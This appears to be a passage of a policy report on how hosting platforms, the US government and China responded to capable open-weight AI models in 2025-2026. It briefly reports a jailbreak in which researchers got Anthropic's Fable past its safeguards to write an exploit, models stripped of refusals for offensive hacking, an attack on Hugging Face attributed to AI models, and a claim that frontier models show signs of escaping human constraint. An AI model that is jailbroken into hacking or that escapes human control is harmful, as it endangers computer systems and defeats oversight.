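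In early October, Hugging Face removed a modified copy of GLM-5.3 that a user called Audnai had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that Audnai still offered another version without safeguards, under a nearly identical name that no longer mentioned offensive cyber. Users had to accept conditions to download it, and Audnai claimed that it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests.

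Hugging Face bans models designed to break into or disrupt computer systems. Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily give it that purpose, so the company could reasonably distinguish between the two versions by how Audnai advertised them. But it has not applied that distinction consistently. Stokel-Walker found that the site still hosted another version of GLM-5.3, whose creators said they had built it for offensive cybersecurity and tested it by making ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one.

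In July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, says it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering finished versions to everybody creates an obvious risk. Hugging Face itself had found that closed models' safeguards hindered its investigation of the July attack.

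Hugging Face does remove ordinary malware. In May 2026 someone uploaded a fake copy of an OpenAI model that installed software for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. Within 18 hours the fake reached the top of the site's trending list, with 244,000 recorded downloads, though that count was probably inflated. Hugging Face then disabled it, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Malware is an easier case because nobody has a legitimate reason to want a program that secretly steals from them.

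Meanwhile, large cloud companies were adding the best Chinese models. Three days after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft's customers could use the model. Officials in Washington were discussing sanctions at the time. Amazon's Bedrock service added K3 in September under a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot, according to 吕's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. No major host is publicly known to have refused K3 or removed the original GLM-5.3, but a cloud company can decide not to offer a model without announcing it.

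### How much pressure it would take to remove a general-purpose model

| Case | Main cause | Time to removal | What people could still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | Host's own judgement, after bad publicity | Days | Copies on other sites |
| Deepfake tools on Hugging Face | Host's own rule, after press reports | Often only once journalists asked | Many similar tools on the same site |
| Modified GLM-5.3 | Host's own rule | Not public | Similar versions on the same site |
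| youtube-dl | Legal demand | The same day | Copies, then the original after 24 days |
| HKmap.live | Government pressure | Two days after public criticism | The website |
| Smart Voting | Threats to prosecute staff | Weeks after the first demands | Recommendations through other channels |
| ICEBlock | Government pressure | Over three months after the first threats | Copies already on phones |
| Models of real people on Civitai | Payment companies | Within about a week | Over 5,000 models on Hugging Face |

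Hosts may give in only over narrow categories, such as sexual deepfakes or a single controversial app, and leave general-purpose models alone. Or they may give in easily, so that anyone who can threaten their reputation or income could get an open model removed. Civitai, Apple and GitHub all removed things within days that they had previously been willing to offer, but so far the first reading fits capable open models better. Hugging Face removed one version of GLM-5.3 for how somebody advertised it, not for what the model could do.

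The difference probably has more to do with money than principle. Civitai could drop models of real people and keep most of its business. Amazon and Microsoft earn money whenever customers run K3, and a card company is unlikely to stop serving either company over it. Nvidia, Hugging Face's new owner, has even more to lose from a general restriction because open models help sell its chips. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive promised that the site would continue to support open models "from every model builder".

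But these companies have not yet faced the kind of pressure that Apple faced over ICEBlock. A serious attack that investigators traced to one open model would embarrass every company that offered it, and the US government could threaten Nvidia's export licences or Amazon's government contracts. The hosts would then have to weigh the income from one model against a much larger business, as Civitai did. They would probably drop that model and keep its competitors. Hugging Face would not need a new rule, because its policy already lets it moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

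Hosts could also restrict who may publish. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, fears that repeated cyberattacks will force open platforms to limit access, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. Platforms could, for example, let only verified members upload models. That would hardly affect Moonshot or Z.ai, which could easily prove their identity, but it would make publishing harder for amateurs, independent researchers and anonymous users who remove models' safeguards.

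## What the United States government did about open models, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 to 2026, two US administrations considered almost every step from an official warning to something close to a general ban on Chinese open models. As of December 2026, the strongest step in force against any open model was an order barring DeepSeek's products from civilian federal agencies. The only models that a federal order took off the market in those years were closed models from American companies.

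### From Biden's order to Trump's Action Plan

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. It also asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting such models, though it might one day. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, decide what would count as a warning sign, and keep the ability to act.

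The export rule of January 2025 was in line with that advice. It exempted open models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so each strong open release would have freed some closed models from control. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes.

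Trump had already cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to make more open models, but left each developer to decide whether to publish. It described open models as useful to startups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and as a way to make American technology the world's standard. Biden's officials had only declined to restrict open models, because there was too little evidence to justify restrictions.

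### Four measures that died in 2025

The best open models were increasingly Chinese, however, and some officials wanted to act against those. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported in July 2026 that the administration had considered four measures the year before:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on the Entity List.
- The NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, considered an advisory about threats from Chinese labs. This would have discouraged American companies from using their models.
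- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- Commerce circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

The third measure might have worked like a ban in practice. Nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and certify that they contain no hidden behaviour, so a cautious cloud company would probably have dropped Chinese models instead of giving the guarantee.

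Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Axios counts Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, among the key voices on that side. The account relies on unnamed people close to the administration, so it may overstate how near any of the measures came to adoption. If it is right, a few advisers effectively vetoed measures they had no formal power to block.

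Individual agencies could protect their own computers without those advisers' consent. The Department of Agriculture has blocked DeepSeek since January 28, 2025, and the Department of Transportation since January 30, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. NASA, the Pentagon, the Navy and the Commerce Department also banned it. By the middle of 2025, Agriculture had recorded one attempt to open it. White House staff informally asked agencies whether anyone was using DeepSeek, but a former official told FedScoop that nothing significant came of it.

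Late in 2025, Congress also restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' systems, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. A broader bill from June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would have created a register of AI systems from foreign adversaries and a procedure for removing a system from the register.

### Mythos and the executive order of June 2

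In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations, to repair their own systems. Within weeks, the White House was considering a formal role for the government in vetting new models. The Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios noted the abrupt change. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Despite this, the White House was now drafting guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models.

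The White House prepared to sign an executive order in late May and invited AI executives to attend, but abruptly postponed the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. Lobbying had reportedly cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). WIRED reported that David Sacks had intervened at the last minute to weaken some provisions.

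The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a three-step review. First, several agencies develop a secret test of how well models can hack, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Finally, the developer and the government jointly choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

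All of this is voluntary. Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. "Publication" covers putting weights on the internet, so the order gave no official a new power to stop an open release. But this provision applies only to that section and leaves intact any powers that other laws provide, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

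### Eighteen days without Fable

Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence for any foreign person to use either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. It did not specify the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

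The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable in a way that got past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, from the line of open models that led to K3. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

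Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but Commerce has not published evidence that it was greater than Anthropic said. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, which is part of Commerce, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The letter's legal basis was also strange. It cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a fixed group of countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners everywhere, according to Harvard Law Review. Members of Congress asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency process and given the public notice that the statute requires before it controls an emerging technology.

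Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. When Keith Self, a Republican, suggested examining the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more security.

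On June 26 the Commerce Department let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that appropriate safeguards were in place against "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to major new models, to warn it quickly about ways round the safeguards, and to supply computing power for government tests.

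The developer of an open model could offer early access too, but not a filter that users cannot remove.

Semafor reported that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved. OpenAI initially planned to release GPT-5.6 only to "a small group of trusted partners". Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in the June order. That makes the voluntary programme look less voluntary, and Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

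Critics worried about the effect on competition. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) raised the possibility that American labs would face a "speed limit" that their Chinese rivals would not. It quoted Kevin Bankston, who co-wrote the history of the Clipper chip, as saying, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market."

### Ten sides to the argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot opened K3 to customers 16 days after Commerce lifted the controls. By then, two people who had shaped Trump's permissive AI policy had less influence in the White House. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) had reported in June that Sacks was stepping back from daily involvement and Krishnan was preparing to leave. Officials who favoured tougher measures had become more vocal but disagreed on what to do, and a senior White House official told WIRED that the dispute was "an argument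 with ten sides".

| Official | Position in July 2026 | Means of acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Played down K3's abilities; considered incentives for American labs to publish weights | Entity List, export licences and supply-chain rules |
| Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary | Called covert distillation theft and threatened sanctions; wanted the US and its allies to build open models faster | Sanctions; also in charge of trade relations with China |
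| Sean Cairncross, national cyber director | Took a harder line on Chinese labs, especially on distillation | Develops policy for the president, but has no licensing power |
| Michael Kratsios, science and technology adviser | Accused Moonshot of distilling Fable; defended open models in general | Advice and public accusations |
| Susie Wiles, chief of staff | Examined proposals from every side | Usually has the final word before they reach the president |
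| David Sacks, outside adviser | Wrote that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop" | A direct line to the president |

The officials with the power to impose restrictions were not always those with the strongest motive to do so. Lutnick could have blacklisted Moonshot, but he had publicly said that K3 performed worse than leading American models, which made it harder to argue that the country needed protection from it. Bessent threatened sanctions but did not impose them, perhaps because they would have disrupted the trade talks he was leading with China.

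Officials found it easier to agree that Moonshot had stolen American technology. Kratsios, Bessent, the trade representative Jamieson Greer and the State Department's Jacob Helberg all made that accusation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Kratsios also wrote that legitimate distillation was vital to open innovation, so he could condemn how Moonshot had made K3 without objecting to its decision to publish the weights.

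Officials considered more severe options in July than in 2025. According to five New York Times sources cited by The Decoder, they discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. They also discussed which models federal agencies could use and whether the Commerce Department should write new rules. The cloud ban would have affected the most people, since hardly anyone can run K3 without a hosting company. The White House preferred bans on particular models to a general ban, according to an earlier Times report that The Decoder summarised.

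After the companies' campaign in late July, the administration held off and turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials told the Times they did not expect tough measures before Xi Jinping's planned September visit to Washington.

### The exemption of August 4

On August 4 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies to discuss the testing framework that the June order had called for. Officials told them the framework would not cover open models, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed this to POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

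The White House chose not to publish the framework. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the text includes an explicit warning against reading it as a restriction on open models after their release.

Cairncross, who wanted to be tough on Chinese labs, also firmly opposed regulation. He told a conference in Las Vegas that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours of getting through the process. Bessent had proposed an independent agency modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers largely regulate themselves.

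Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy defended the exemption. He told Axios that the framework asks companies to cooperate before release, so it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". That is a good reason to expect little cooperation from Moonshot or Alibaba, which have little to gain from showing the NSA an unreleased model, but it doesn't justify exempting Amazon or OpenAI when they publish weights.

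Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could help Chinese open developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution inferred that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

### Why closed models and not open ones

In June the government stopped a closed American model over a weakness that, according to Anthropic's tests, gave hackers only what they could already get from Kimi K2.7, an open model. In August it excluded open models even from voluntary testing. The danger of the models, the ease of controlling them, pressure from industry and diplomacy with China could each partly explain why the government treated open and closed models differently.

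Anthropic got attention partly because Mythos 5 was dangerous. It was probably better at hacking than any open model, and K3 later got only to step 17 on average in the simulated network attack described earlier, well behind the best closed models. But danger doesn't explain the exemption for open models. The June order already limited the programme to models above a threshold, so the exemption matters only for open models that are dangerous enough to test. The threshold is secret, but if it were step 20 of that attack, K3 would fall below it without any exemption, while an American open model that reached step 22 would escape testing only because its developer planned to publish the weights.

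Ease of control explains the June order better. One letter to a company in San Francisco took two models offline worldwide, and no letter could have done that to K3 after July 27. Ease of control also explains why the White House could limit OpenAI's release just by asking. But it does not explain why the framework exempts American open models, since the government can reach their developers as easily as it can reach Anthropic until the models are published. If ease of control had guided the government, it would have tested those models with particular care, because it could not restrict them effectively after publication.

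Pressure from industry is the better explanation for the exemption. Reflection AI had argued for one in June, hundreds of companies had signed the July letter by early August, and the Times' sources said that the outcry had changed the administration's plans. But the companies were asking for something many officials already wanted. The Action Plan had endorsed open models a year earlier, and Trump's advisers had stopped the four measures of 2025 before the letter was written. If the White House had been determined to test open models, the letter might not have stopped it.

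Industry pressure did not work for every company. Anthropic lost its two newest models for 18 days, and Amodei did not get the mandatory tests he wanted for both open and closed models. The administration's hostility to Anthropic may have played a part. WIRED reported that Lutnick had imposed the controls to bring the company "to heel". Hostility cannot be the only reason, though, because the White House also held back OpenAI, whose president had given millions of dollars to a super PAC that supports Trump.

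Diplomacy with China best explains the timing. The August decision came less than two months before Xi's planned visit, and the government did not announce a ban or binding rule against Chinese AI companies until October, after the visit. Diplomacy does not explain why the administration spared American open models or rejected the 2025 measures. The pressure on Chinese labs also did not become much more severe after September. By early December, the government had not added any major Chinese developer of open models to the Entity List over its models.

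These explanations are compatible. When officials were alarmed, they restricted the models they could most easily control, and companies and sympathetic advisers kept them from extending that control to open models. The White House official's mention of "ten sides" may be the most useful clue, because a divided administration is more likely to send one letter than to agree on a general rule.

### A purchasing ban that stayed quiet for three months

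While the White House publicly defended open models, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) banned some of them from government computers. On July 24, the day the companies published their open letter, DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order requiring civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. DHS did not make the order public until October 19, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

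The delay spared the administration a public dispute with Beijing before Xi's planned visit, though it may have had a bureaucratic cause. Agencies had 60 days from the signing to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), so the delay meant that this period ended almost a month before the public knew about the order.

Mullin acted under a 2018 law on the security of the government's supply chain. The order does not apply to Pentagon purchases, the intelligence agencies or national security systems, which have their own rules. DHS must review it every year. Several states, including New York, Tennessee and Virginia, already had similar bans covering government devices, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*.

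Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own app and online service. The department warned that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the authorities could obtain it, and that researchers had found serious flaws in its iPhone app. An agency that ran DeepSeek's open weights on its own servers would avoid both problems, because it would not need to use the app or send data to DeepSeek. Only two of the reported concerns apply to that use. One is that the models could give inaccurate, biased or harmful answers, and the other is that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The published accounts of the order cite no example of such malware or vulnerabilities.

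DHS banned DeepSeek's open weights anyway. The order also covers third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Many federal contractors must now check whether they or their subcontractors have supplied or used such products in their government work, and report any they find within three business days.

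It is unclear how far that phrase extends. It plainly covers a chatbot that runs on DeepSeek's R1. But DeepSeek has also published small models that it made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. A company could improve one of those, rename it and sell it to a second company, whose customers might never learn where it came from. A strict reading might even include ordinary software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help. A contractor that cannot trace its suppliers' models may avoid anything that might be Chinese, and the ban would then affect more products than DHS named.

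In September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the kind of warning that officials had dropped in 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai as companies linked to large-scale distillation of American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies were warning about how these companies allegedly trained their models, and did not find that the published weights were unsafe to use.

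### What Congress has proposed

The Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, made the most detailed proposals in a report published on November 20. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models. They want to ban these models from federal systems and sensitive infrastructure, as mentioned earlier, and from work on federal contracts. They also want to stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending that money on Chinese models.

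The investigation found heavy use but no clear harm. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that open models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of American requests through OpenRouter in August 2026, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). The share across the whole economy is unknown because OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that run models on their own machines. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. Yeni Şafak noted that the investigation's report did not establish that Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere had suffered a cyberattack or leaked sensitive information because of a Chinese model.

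Uren calls the report's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". The report warns that ordinary security evaluations might miss problems in the models, but Uren thinks this is true of any AI system. DoorDash told the investigators that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model files. Uren thinks the larger risk is that cheap Chinese models will outcompete American ones, and he likes the report's proposal for dealing with it.

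That proposal is for a national programme to build American open models. It would give developers publicly funded computing power, shared evaluation facilities, and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Washington accuses Moonshot of secretly using American frontier models for training, which this access would let American developers do openly. It would be difficult to arrange, because it would require either the consent of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI or a law to compel them.

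The chairs did not propose a general ban. In July they wrote to DoorDash that low prices and good performance did not remove the need for safeguards, but that the federal government should tailor them to sensitive and high-risk uses, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Their investigation may still have influenced private companies. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor also had a commercial reason, because its new owner, SpaceX, develops the competing Grok models.

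The China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, would turn part of this agenda into law. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced it on October 1. It would bar Chinese open models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk reported. The ban would cover Kimi, Qwen and GLM as well as DeepSeek. The bill was still with the House Oversight Committee in November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Gottheimer and a different Republican have a separate bill that would require the NSA to review powerful models before release.

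The annual defence bill could be a faster route, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades and members often attach other measures to it. The House passed its version 219 to 206 on July 22, a week after Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the proposals, which include prohibitions on certain suppliers.

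Any limit in the final bill on the Pentagon's use of Chinese models, or of products derived from them, would be another purchasing ban, and as with the DHS order, it would be difficult to define what counts as a derivative. The House and Senate had not agreed on a final text by December 1. Most of the public argument was about chips, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

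### How far each measure went

The table places the main measures on the range set out at the beginning, from an official warning to a ban on possession.

| Measure | Step | Models or companies affected | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint advisory on distillation | Official warning | Six Chinese developers | Issued in September |
| Compulsory disclosure by American users | Stronger than a warning, weaker than a ban | Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
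| DHS order | Purchasing ban | DeepSeek and products built on its models | In force since July |
| China FIREWALL Act | Purchasing ban | All Chinese open models | Not passed |
| House committees' proposals | Purchasing ban, plus limits in critical infrastructure | All Chinese models | Recommendations only |
| Executive order on hosting | Liability for hosts | Chinese models | Dropped in 2025 |
| Entity List designations | Trade blacklist | Chinese AI labs | Considered in 2025 and 2026, not adopted |
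| Sanctions and a ban on cloud deals | Close to a general ban on commercial use | Chinese makers of open models | Considered in July, not adopted |
| Voluntary framework | Testing before release | Closed frontier models | Adopted but not published |
| June directive | Licensing, imposed after release | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted after 18 days |

The only measure that has taken effect against an open model is a purchasing ban. None of these proposals would have made it an offence for a private person to keep a copy of K3 on a hard drive.

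The record fits none of the earlier predictions completely. If officials had cared mainly about security, their rules would have covered every sufficiently dangerous model. The June directive seems to fit that motive, but the exemption does not, nor does the lack of any federal restriction on GLM-5.3 after CAISI reported on its hacking ability.

The rivalry view better explains the DHS order and the bills in Congress, which apply only to Chinese products. It also explains the effort to build American alternatives. But rivalry alone would not lead a government to suspend its own country's best models. On chips, the administration was even helping some Chinese rivals. Lau and colleagues reported that by May, Commerce had approved 75,000 advanced chips for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, though none had shipped.

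The theory that the closed labs captured their regulators fits the record worst. OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly sought curbs on Chinese open models, but the government's testing programme covers their closed models and exempts their open competitors. The November chip rule may yet help them by slowing the development of the next Chinese models, but it has been in force for less than three weeks.

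The DHS ban was easy to impose because many agencies had already blocked DeepSeek, but officials kept it quiet for three months. Officials who mainly wanted to avoid blame would have preferred a measure that was visible as well as easy, and any who wanted credit for the ban would have announced it sooner.

The United States government has not yet had to respond to a serious attack traced to an open model, which is the case Aschenbrenner's prediction depends on. Its response to Fable is an imperfect guide, because officials acted within three days of release, before anyone had reported serious harm, and could reverse their decision when Anthropic changed its safeguards. With an open model, they would have to act against the companies that host it, using the sanctions or cloud ban they considered in July and decided not to use.

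## What China and the European Union have chosen

The Chinese government can order Moonshot or DeepSeek to keep a model's weights private, which the US government cannot do. Although China censors more than almost any other country, it let DeepSeek publish R1 in January 2025 and has let Chinese developers publish a series of stronger models since. The European Union censors far less, yet it already has a law with specific duties for open models, while China's controls on them are mostly still a draft.

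### How China censors chatbots but allows downloads

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state, among other things. They apply to companies that offer a service such as a chatbot to the public in mainland China, but not to companies that develop a model without offering it there. A company that only publishes a model's weights on Hugging Face is therefore largely exempt.

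In China, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities before it launches a service that could influence public opinion. It must also verify its users' identities. Companies had filed 868 services by April 2026, according to *AI needs guardrails, not gatekeepers*, an opinion piece in the state newspaper Global Times.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes the assessment in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Companies run a long series of tests, send the results to the internet regulator, and give it accounts to run its own tests. Historically they have not had to hand over the weights. Most of the work concerns political content and social issues. In 2023 companies delayed models for three to six months while regulators worked out the procedure, but Sheehan says the process has since become more like registration.

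This system controls how people in China use a model without controlling the file, and it does little about copies abroad. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors. Chinese developers kept publishing weights, so Beijing apparently did not consider uncensored copies abroad enough reason to stop them.

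### Why Beijing has tolerated the risk

Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, notes that Beijing could have blocked the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but did not. He infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

He thinks they also see large benefits. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world, which may improve foreigners' opinion of China and bring customers to its cloud companies. Open models also help startups attract investors and staff. A company short of chips can let others run its model while it trains the next one. Cheap open models also undercut American AI companies' high prices, which may please leaders who resent American chip controls.

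Webster considers political dissent an unlikely reason for a crackdown, although it is the danger outsiders mention most often. A dissident would need to reach many people to threaten the Communist Party, and the platforms for doing so verify identities and monitor posts. The models also have some political restrictions in their weights, and the hardware to run the best ones at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. He adds that the Party would be in danger with or without AI if discontent were widespread enough to overwhelm the police.

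His point about hardware is weaker than his point about platforms. A dissident could run a small model on a laptop and retrain it to ignore the restrictions, but would still have to get its output past the censors.

Webster thinks cyberattacks are more likely to change Beijing's mind. A stronger open model would not help every attacker, though. The US government can already use better closed models against China, and an unskilled criminal may lack the expertise and computing power to use a stronger model well. The danger would come from an attacker who has the skill, money and motive to attack China and lacks only a good enough model, but Webster is not sure that anyone fits that description. A disaster abroad could also harm China's reputation if investigators traced it to a Chinese model, which Webster compares to the recriminations over Covid.

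A demonstration that a model could help make a biological or chemical weapon might also alarm China's leaders. But they could still allow open releases and require developers to remove hazardous material from the training data or strengthen the model's refusals.

Webster also explains why Beijing may feel able to wait. If the best Chinese open models are about six months behind the American frontier, American companies will probably discover any new danger first. Chinese officials could then block the next release or require a specific safeguard.

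That plan depends on American companies revealing what went wrong, and on Beijing reacting within the six months. Beijing has already spent about that long on its formal rules. In July, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month to discuss limits on advanced models, both closed and open. The rules were still a draft in early December. Officials could act much faster by telephoning the companies, though, because there are only a few of them.

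### Xi's speech and the Qiushi essay

Xi Jinping addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, the day after Moonshot opened K3 to customers. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for better measures "to forestall loss of control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint China often makes about American export controls.

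Webster thinks the speech shows that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. He disagrees with the foreign observers who took the line about open source as a promise to keep releasing weights. The phrase goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, written before today's language models existed, when it meant sharing technology in general.

In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much stronger warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally, 青 (2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. 青 adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations, and that it might even threaten human survival.

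The essay mentions open models mostly in passing. It says that criminals have used open-source tools to mass-produce fake content, and that flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026. But it says that incompatible rules for reporting flaws made the harm worse, and does not suggest that developers stop publishing their models. It recommends sharing safety tools as open source and says that rivalry between countries has unfortunately hindered cooperation on open source.

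*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, but cautions that some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The language is better evidence that Party writers may now discuss such risks openly than that Beijing is about to restrict open models. An earlier commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), blamed lax American regulation for the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's closed models, but still urged countries to encourage open source.

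### What the October draft would do

The proposal of October 16 would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for another 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The announcement by 商务部 (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce, excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

Under the draft, exporting the weights of the largest and best models would require a licence. To support open source, the ministry proposes "automatic" licences, which would let a company go ahead with an export once it had registered it, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* explain how the draft treats other ways of supplying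 a model to foreigners.

| Situation | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| The weights are already public | No control |
| A developer publishes the weights of a new model that needs a licence | Automatic licence |
| Foreigners use such a model through an app or programming interface | No control |
| A company installs such a model on servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic if the provider owns the servers |
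| The technology is on the prohibited list and not yet public | No export |

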